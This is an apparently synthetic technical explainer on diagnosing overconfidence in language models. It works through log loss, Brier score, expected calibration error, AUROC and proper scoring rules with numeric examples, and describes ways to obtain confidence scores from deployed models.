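# Diagnosing overconfidence in language models from the gap between loss and accuracy

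## What accuracy, log loss and calibration measure

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, so every answer it gives comes with probabilities attached. The model is overconfident when those probabilities are higher than its record justifies, for example when it gives 99% to each of a set of answers and only 80% of them are correct. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is the headline score on most tests, but it doesn't measure whether a model is overconfident. A new version of a model may be more accurate than the old one while its probabilities are less trustworthy. Log loss measures the quality of the probabilities themselves. When accuracy rises but log loss stops improving or gets worse, the usual cause is confident errors.

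Weather forecasters debated how to grade probabilities long before language models existed, and most of the tools come from them and from statisticians. AI developers use these tools unevenly. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. The omission is odd because the standard calibration measures require only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was correct.

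### Where the probabilities come from

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and all other tokens get negligible probability. A gets 80% of the probability if its logit is 1.39 above B's and 99% if it is 4.60 above, but the model's answer is A in both cases.

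The probability a language model gives to a piece of text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, given all the tokens before it. If three tokens each have a probability of 90%, the phrase they form has a probability of 73%. Training on text adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This quantity, called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is log loss applied to the next token, whereas the log loss that matters for overconfidence applies to answers to questions.

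Confidence here means the estimated probability that an answer is correct. The estimate can come from any source, such as token probabilities, a percentage the model writes in its reply, or the agreement among repeated samples.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has learned only to predict text. Lambert compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

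Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of model into the second. It usually starts with more next-token prediction, now on example questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and training then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert points out that this changes the unit of training from a single token to the whole response.

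Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check of whether the output is correct. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the method under that name in *Tülu 3*. Their model received a reward only if its output passed the check, which suits mathematics and instructions with precise, testable constraints. They applied RLVR last, after a stage of training on worked examples and a stage of preference tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the typical reward as 0 or 1.

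### Accuracy and log loss

Two models could each answer eight of the same ten two-option questions correctly, one with 80% confidence in every answer and the other with 99%.

Accuracy is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly. It is 80% for both models because it doesn't depend on their confidence.

Log loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out true:

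log loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of questions and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the right option for question i. When the model answers correctly, pᵢ is its confidence. When it answers wrongly, pᵢ is the remaining probability, which is 20% for one model and 1% for the other.

- 80% model: (8 × 0.223 + 2 × 1.609) / 10 = 0.50
- 99% model: (8 × 0.010 + 2 × 4.605) / 10 = 0.93

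Lower log loss is better. Before averaging, the 99% model gains a little on each of its eight correct answers, about 1.7 in total, but does worse by 6.0 in total on its two errors. Those two errors account for almost all of its loss.

A model that gave 50% to each option on every question would provide no information about the answers, and its log loss would be 0.69. By log loss, the 99% model does worse, at 0.93, even though it is right eight times out of ten.

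Log loss has no upper limit, and giving zero probability to even one answer marked correct makes the average infinite. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts this sensitivity to single data points as a defect, particularly where some of the answer keys are wrong. The criticism is fair, because if the key has an error and the model gave 99.99% to the answer that was actually right, that one question adds 9.2 to the total, more than the 80% model's total for all ten questions.

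Published log loss figures may not be comparable, because papers calculate them differently. With more than two options, one can compute log loss from the probability on the correct option, or from the confidence in the chosen answer and whether it was right. The two results differ because, after a wrong answer at 99% confidence, for example, the remaining options share 1%, so the correct one may have had much less than 1%. Some papers report a sum instead of an average. Lane's formula for many options also divides by the number of options.

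### The Brier score

The Brier score replaces the logarithm with a square. Write cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The 80% model has a Brier score of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and the 99% model has a score of (8 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.9801) / 10 = 0.196. Lower is better, as with log loss, and the order of the two models is the same, but the gap between them is much smaller because no single answer can add more than 1 to the sum. A model that says 50% to everything gets 0.25, so the 99% model does better than this uninformative model on the Brier score but worse on log loss. Both measures are reasonable, but log loss penalizes extreme errors more heavily, so anyone who cares mainly about confident mistakes has reason to prefer it.

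Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The ten forecasts in his example scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those from the formula above. The doubled version is still in use, for instance in *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classifiers. Brier also recognised that forecasters might be tempted to bluff, and wrote that one who forecasts only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it is "fooling nobody but himself".

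### Calibration, and how to read a reliability diagram

Both scores so far mix two things together: how often the model is right, and how well its confidence fits. Calibration is the second thing alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. As Lane notes, the confidence of a single answer at 70% must differ from the outcome, by 0.3 if the answer is correct and 0.7 if it is wrong, yet ten such answers with seven correct are perfectly calibrated. In the ten-question example, the 80% model is calibrated and the 99% model is overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeds its share of correct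 answers.

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The 80% model has a single point at (0.80, 0.80), on the diagonal. The 99% model has a single point at (0.99, 0.80), 19 percentage points below the diagonal. Lane advises placing each marker at the bin's average confidence rather than its midpoint. With a bin from 0.9 to 1.0, using the midpoint would place the 99% model's marker at 0.95 and make the gap look like 15 percentage points.

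Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a modern 110-layer one. The older network's bars followed the diagonal. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

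ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are their accuracy and average confidence. With all answers in one bin, the ECE is 0 for the 80% model and 0.19 for the 99% model.

Real models' confidence varies from answer to answer, so the choice of bins can affect the ECE. Suppose a third model also gets eight of the ten questions right, with 90% confidence in seven of its correct answers, 60% in the eighth, and 70% in both of its wrong ones. With ten bins of equal width, these answers fall into three bins and the ECE is 0.25. With two bins, the same answers all fall into the upper one, where average confidence is 83% and accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0.03. Ten questions are far too few for ten bins, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on binning choices in general, and that papers rarely justify theirs. A reliability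 diagram has a related weakness because it does not show how many answers each point represents, so readers could not see that the third model's most alarming point, 0% accuracy at 70% confidence, is based on only two answers.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The 80% model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the two errors because it is the same for all ten answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

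A tie counts as half by the usual convention, so the 80% model and the 99% model both get 0.5. The third model has eight correct answers and two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

If the same model reported 99.9% instead of 90%, 99% instead of 70% and 98% instead of 60%, its answers would keep the same order of confidence. All 16 comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer would come out as before, so AUROC would stay at 0.875, but log loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.92.

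| Confidence in the ten answers | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% throughout | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% throughout | 80% | 0.93 | 0.196 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Mixed, from 60% to 90% | 80% | 0.37 | 0.121 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| The same, inflated | 80% | 0.92 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.875 |

Whether AUROC is less useful than calibration once a model is in use, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude, depends on how its confidence scores are used. Only the ranking of the scores matters when the least certain fifth of the answers go to a person for checking, and AUROC measures that ranking. But it doesn't measure whether answers given 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, which matters to someone who will act on that number.

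### Proper scoring rules

Log loss and the Brier score deserve more trust than measures that only look sensible, because both are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

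Log loss is strictly proper. If p is the true probability that an answer is correct and q is the confidence the model reports, expected log loss is lowest only when q = p.

1. The expected loss is L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).
2. Its slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below q = p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at q = p.

The expected Brier score is also lowest when the reported probability q equals the true probability p. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) gives the expected score as p − 2pq + q², whose slope with respect to q, 2(q − p), is zero only when q = p. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, uses the example of an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. Reporting 70% gives an expected log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for reporting 90% and 0.69 for reporting 50%.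 The expected Brier score is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for either of the other two.

ECE has no such guarantee. A model can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, as the 80% model does. Its confidence then doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right, even if the model could have told them apart.

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule by Gneiting and Raftery's definition, although Roitman says it is not. It is not strictly proper, because a model can get the best expected score without reporting the true probability. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A has an 80% chance of being right. A model's expected accuracy is 80% whether it reports 51%, 80% or 99% for A, so accuracy does not penalize exaggerated confidence. Expected accuracy changes only when the reported probability for A drops below 50%, because the model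 then answers B and its expected accuracy falls to 20%.

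## How accuracy can improve while log loss gets worse

Accuracy ignores confidence, while log loss penalizes confident errors without limit. A model can therefore get a few more questions right and still have a much worse log loss if it also becomes more confident in the answers it still gets wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions before and after some extra training. Before, it gets 71 right, and gives the truth a probability of 0.9 on those and 0.2 on the other 29. After, it gets 73 right, and gives the truth 0.99 on those and 0.01 on the other 27. Accuracy has gone up by two percentage points, but log loss has more than doubled:

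- before: 0.71 × 0.105 + 0.29 × 1.609 = 0.54
- after: 0.73 × 0.010 + 0.27 × 4.605 = 1.25

If no question went from right to wrong, the change in the total over all 100 questions breaks down like this:

| Questions | Probability of the truth | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 71 right both times | 0.9 to 0.99 | −6.8 |
| 2 wrong, then right | 0.2 to 0.99 | −3.2 |
| 27 wrong both times | 0.2 to 0.01 | +80.9 |

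Before the extra training, the model was already overconfident, since its confidence averaged 87% and it got 71% of questions right. Now its confidence is 99% on every question and it gets 73% right. Users can also no longer use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they could do before, when its confidence was 90% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones.

### What a low loss guarantees

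Although the two measures can move in opposite directions, they are not independent. A low log loss forces the error rate to be low as well:

1. If the model's top choice is wrong, some other option has at least as much probability as the truth. The two can't add up to more than 1, so the truth has at most 1/2.
2. Each wrong answer therefore costs at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, which is 0.693.
3. Right answers cost at least zero, so log loss ≥ error rate × ln 2, and error rate ≤ log loss / ln 2.

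A log loss of 0.1 means that at most 14.4% of answers are wrong, and a log loss of 0.01 means that at most 1.4% are. If the log loss is 0.693 or higher, every answer could be wrong.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee low log loss. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right has a log loss of at least 0.69, about the same as coin flipping, if it gave the correct answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰ on the question it missed. But a model that gets all 100 right with 51% confidence has a log loss of 0.67, and it is underconfident. High loss alongside high accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect overconfidence, but it isn't proof.

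With more than two options, the probability a model gives the correct option often doesn't determine whether its answer is right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which the correct option gets 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, and wrong if one of them gets all of it. If the correct option gets more than 0.5, the model must be right.

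The bound also applies only when the loss and the accuracy come from the same probabilities on the same questions, so it doesn't link a model's accuracy on an exam to its next-token loss on ordinary text.

### Why the logits keep growing

Networks are usually trained to reduce log loss on the training examples, but their log loss can still get worse on questions they have not seen.

With two options, the loss on a question is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. If a network already gets every training example right, doubling all its logits changes none of its answers but lowers its training loss. On an example with m = 2, the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, and a second doubling lowers it to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so larger logits would always reduce it further. On a test question where the network prefers the wrong option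 and m = −2, the same two doublings raise the loss from 2.1 to 4.0 and then to 8.0.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that accuracy can improve while log loss gets worse in a simple case. It studies linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results, on training data they can classify without error. Gradient descent, the standard method of lowering a loss in many small steps, makes the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weight vector determines which class the classifier picks, and its length determines how confident the classifier is. As the vector grows, its direction slowly approaches the one whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the two classes, which often means fewer mistakes on new data. But if that final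 boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

They saw the same thing in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, with a brief rise on the way. Over the same period, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled. Dividing the loss among only the wrong answers gives about 4 per wrong answer at epoch 50 and about 13 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13 means the correct class was given a probability of about two in a million.

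The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer. It also depends on the training method. When Soudry and colleagues used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the classifier reached zero training error but did not converge to the widest-margin boundary. The growth of the weights is harder to avoid, because no finite weights bring the loss on separable data to zero.

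Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and that developers should use validation error to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for people who use only the model's top answer, but the model at epoch 4,000 is worse for anyone who uses its probabilities.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence that the wrong answers are responsible. The researchers trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the test loss separately for right and wrong answers. After they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 150, the average test loss rose markedly, and so did the ECE. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. Part of the rise among wrong answers could be a selection effect, since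 the easier mistakes leave that group as the network improves, but selection can't explain the rise in loss over the whole test set.

Stopping training before the loss rises is an imperfect remedy. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best validation ECE, it was better calibrated on the test set, but its test error was significantly higher. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the calibration and refinement parts of the loss reach their lowest points at different times, so picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss is also a compromise.

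### What Guo and colleagues found, and what changed

Most of this work began when Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and plotted test error and test loss together. Both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the training steps became smaller. The loss then rose while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was trading the quality of its probabilities for accuracy. In their account, overfitting in large networks shows up in the probabilities rather than in the share of wrong answers.

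They also varied the design of the networks to see what went along with miscalibration:

- **Depth and width.** Adding layers, or adding filters to each layer, could reduce the error but raised the ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights during training. Networks with less of it were worse calibrated, and calibration kept improving as the penalty grew, well past the point where accuracy was best.
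- **Batch normalization.** This technique, which stabilizes training by rescaling the signals inside the network, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated.

Guo and colleagues say that they cannot claim causality, but the first two results are what we would expect from logit growth. A larger network can more easily get all its training examples right. After that, the main way left to reduce the loss is to increase the logits, which weight decay discourages.

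*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. Vision Transformers, which process images with an architecture designed for language, were among the best. Many readers had concluded from Guo and colleagues' paper that more accurate networks are worse calibrated, but within a few years that was no longer a safe generalization for image classifiers.

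The older pattern still held within families, where larger models usually had somewhat higher calibration error but lower classification error. Longer pretraining had a similar effect in the one family where Minderer and colleagues isolated it. They also varied the amount of pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images and found no consistent effect on calibration. Neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, so they suspected the architecture.

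In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer image models and found them underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Accuracy had improved and calibration had worsened, as in 2017, but this time confidence was too low. The newer models' calibration error shrank on distorted images, because distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of the underconfidence.

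The role of architecture also looks less settled. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design, were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images. So we can't infer from a new model's higher accuracy alone whether its confidence is too high or too low.

### Language models and repeated training data

An image classifier's training loss is the log loss on its answers, but a language model's training loss is usually the log loss on text, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with the model's confidence in its answers.

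*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports an experiment in which an ordinary left-to-right language model with one billion parameters was trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its loss on validation text began to rise, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving. Accuracy depends on the gap between the probabilities of the correct and wrong options, and that gap kept widening even though the text of both had become less probable.

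The two kinds of loss can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of the true option rises from 10 to 12 and that of the only wrong option rises from 11 to 14. The model has become worse at predicting the text of both options. But if we rescale the two likelihoods so that they add up to 1, the probability of the true option rises from 73% to 88%, and the log loss on the answer falls from 0.31 to 0.13.

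This doesn't rule out overconfidence, because the widening gap is an average over questions. The average can widen even if the gap grows in the wrong direction on some of them. The paper suggests that repetition makes the model too confident about certain stretches of text.

Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset many times, so the same divergence appears there too. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, to route requests to suitable AI models. Its loss and F1 score come from the same probabilities, but F1, which combines missed labels and false alarms, depends only on whether each probability is above or below 50%. Averaged over 20 runs, validation loss reached its minimum of 0.303 after four or five epochs and then rose, while F1 kept rising slightly, to about 0.91. The paper describes the overfitting as mild.

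Larger gains appear when the score counts completed tasks and the loss measures how well the model predicts someone else's solution. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned household tasks in a text-based simulation. Validation loss reached its lowest point within the first few of 50 epochs and then rose steadily, while the success rate could keep improving much later, even on tasks harder than those in training. Performance dropped sharply at a few late checkpoints.

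*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares models fine-tuned on long worked solutions with the same total number of training updates. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% accuracy on three hard science and mathematics tests after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, although validation loss kept rising with repetition.

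Much of this improvement may not come from better judgement about answers. The models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their responses before hitting the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response can't be correct. Too much repetition can also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

Rising loss is sometimes a sign that training has gone on too long. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on four commercial datasets and found that validation loss got worse after about two epochs. With further training, output quality, as graded by an automated judge, did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. With the same model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss tended to go with higher quality,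 so loss was a reasonable way to choose between runs, but it failed as a way to compare different model families.

Repeating data is only one route to overconfidence in a language model; training on rewards is another.

### When loss improves first

The opposite divergence is common too. Log loss can improve for a long time while accuracy stays where it was.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) looked at six tasks on which Google's LaMDA models scored close to random guessing at sizes up to about 27 billion parameters and improved only above that size. Log loss on all six tasks improved steadily over the same range, so the small models were getting better in some way that the scores didn't measure.

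Loss can fall while accuracy stays flat when the correct option gains probability but remains less likely than a wrong one. Suppose that on a four-option question the correct option goes from 5% to 35%, while the most likely option, which is wrong, goes from 85% to 45%. The loss falls from 3.00 to 1.05, but the model's answer is still wrong. A small further shift in the same direction would make it right, which is why accuracy can jump after a long flat stretch.

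Log loss can also improve without accuracy improving if the model becomes less confident in its guesses. A model that guesses at random between two options with 99% confidence has an accuracy of 50% and a log loss of 2.31. If its confidence drops to just over 50%, its accuracy stays the same and its log loss falls to 0.69. The LaMDA results on three multiple-choice tasks fit this pattern. The average loss fell for both the correct and incorrect options, according to the paper because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two loss curves separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy rose substantially. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

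Schaeffer and colleagues studied where the correlation between scale and score weakens. Using five families of language models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely each question's score correlated with training compute. On a set of school science questions, the correlation for the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 on roughly 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, the correlation was above 0.75 on only 40% of questions, and switching to accuracy weakened it further. The correlation weakens because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale, and they can vary by orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct answer.

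A flat accuracy curve does not always hide progress, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two large multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score all stayed flat as the loss on pretraining text fell, and improved only once that loss dropped below a certain level.

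*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives machine translation as an example of a task where pretraining loss can keep falling while the standard measures of translation quality decline.

This makes accuracy hard to forecast from small models, though papers disagree about how hard. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) finds standard forecasts of that kind much less reliable, with a median error of 21 percentage points for the largest models. It reduced the median error to 4.3 points by giving the small models hints, which raised their scores above zero and so provided a trend to extrapolate.

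## Getting a confidence and a loss from a deployed model

Developers who have a model's weights can compute the probability it gives to any text. People who use a chat model through a company's API (the interface that lets a program send it questions) often get only the reply, so they have to decide what "loss" means for a reply and then find a confidence to compute that loss from.

Suppose a chat model faces the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives Sydney a probability of 60%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%. Its answer is Sydney, which is wrong. One possible loss scores the probability of the reference answer, meaning the one in the answer key. This reference loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The alternative is to score the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. If c is that confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

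own-answer loss = −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

which is −ln 0.4 = 0.92 here.

The two losses are equal whenever the model is right but can differ widely when it is wrong. If Canberra had 1% and Melbourne 39%, the reference loss would rise to 4.61 and the own-answer loss would still be 0.92. Reference loss measures how close the model came to the correct answer, which helps in tracking progress between versions. Own-answer loss measures whether the model's confidence in its replies is justified, so it is the one to use to diagnose overconfidence.

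*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) requires that the confidence and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer. When Kim and Kang deliberately measured confidence in the reference answer instead, the average token-based confidence fell by 0.458 under the prompt that had produced the model's answers. This mistake could make an overconfident model look cautious.

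Reference loss is also harder to get. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed APIs return probabilities for the tokens a model generates but can't score text the user supplies.

### What APIs return

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which closed models return log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and o1 and GPT-5 don't return them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't, and Anthropic's Claude models never have. Where OpenAI still offers log-probabilities, it has cut the maximum number of alternatives per token from 20 to 5.

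Less prominent models are not much more likely to provide log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded, or 23%. People who run an open-weight model themselves can compute them directly.

| Source of confidence | What the API must return | Cost per question |
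|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | Log-probabilities of the letters | One short call |
| True/False check | Log-probabilities of two tokens | One call for the answer, one short call for the check |
| Sequence probability | Log-probabilities of all answer tokens | One call |
| Semantic confidence | Text | One call per sample, plus the grouping |
| Stated confidence | Text | One call |

### Answer letters

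Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, and *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) both use essentially this procedure:

1. Ask for a single letter as the reply.
2. Read the probability of each listed letter at that position.
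3. Divide each probability by their sum.
4. Take the top letter as the answer and its share as the confidence.

If options A, B, C and D have probabilities of 54%, 18%, 6% and 2%, the probabilities add up to 80%, and the confidence in A is 54/80 = 67.5%. This method also gives the reference loss, because it produces a probability for every option.

The missing 20% belongs to other tokens, such as the start of a sentence. If the letters shared only 5%, the rescaled confidence would describe a reply the model would rarely give. Müller and colleagues therefore chose, for each model, the prompt that put the most probability on the letters. Models can also favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of the options' content. An API that returns only the top five tokens may leave out one of the letters.

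A similar method works for free-text answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and divided the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". The result is the model's probability that a finished answer is true, which may differ from its probability of producing that answer.

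### Sequence probability

For a free-text answer y of T tokens to a question x, one can use the product of the token probabilities, p(y | x), as the confidence. This is the probability of one exact string, so an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, such as "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". Longer strings also usually have lower probabilities. For example, two tokens at 90% each give 81%, and ten give 35%.

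Length normalization takes the T-th root, p(y | x)^(1/T), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both strings of 90% tokens now score 90%. But the score is no longer the probability of anything, and many high-probability tokens can obscure a low-probability one. For example, if the token that names the city in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 30% and the other nine have 99% each, the plain product is 27%, close to the model's probability for that city, while the normalized score is 88%.

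Sequence probability also depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and computed its length-normalized probability after different prompts, for five open models on four sets of questions. After the bare question, the average probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answer, the average was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The models therefore mostly looked underconfident with the first prompt and overconfident with the second, even though the answers were the same. The ranking of answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Kim and Kang recommend computing the score with the prompt that will be used, and publishing that prompt in full.

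Normalizing over a whole chain of reasoning works badly. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried it with eight models on four mathematics benchmarks and found an average ECE of 39.3%. Counting the tokens at which two models strongly disagreed, and lowering the confidence for each one, reduced the average to 13.0%.

### Why answer tokens mislead for reasoning models

The probability of the final answer's tokens alone is a poor measure of a reasoning model's confidence, because the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes them. Once the reasoning contains "so the total is 42", the model only has to copy the number, so it gives that number a probability close to 1.

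What we want is the probability of the answer given the question, which is an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

The probabilities of the answer tokens measure only how likely the answer is given the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote. Suppose six out of ten chains end in 42 and four end in 48, and the model copies its result into the answer with 99% probability each time. The answer tokens then give 99% confidence in whichever number the chain reached, although the model answers 42 only about 60% of the time.

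In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured answer-token probabilities in a model they had trained with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. Accuracy was 63%, and the average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, which fits a confidence of about 99% on every question. They attribute this overconfidence to the model committing to an answer during its reasoning.

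These probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods compared, so the small differences just below 100% separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. They could help choose which answers a person should check, but they are not reliable estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

This inflation doesn't occur in every model. Müller and colleagues found that after reasoning, the letter probabilities collapsed onto one letter in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral models. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which explored several options at length in their reasoning, the probabilities stayed spread out and were often about as well calibrated as in the base models, or better. A histogram of a model's confidences shows which pattern it follows.

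### Semantic confidence

Sampling the whole reply many times, reasoning included, avoids the copying problem and requires only text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do it as follows:

1. Ask the same question repeatedly at temperature 1. They drew 50 samples.
2. Reduce each reply to a short answer. A simple program can extract the result of a calculation, and for other replies they used a language model.
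3. Group the short answers by meaning. A model judge decides whether, say, "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" are the same answer to the question.
4. Take the largest group as the model's answer.
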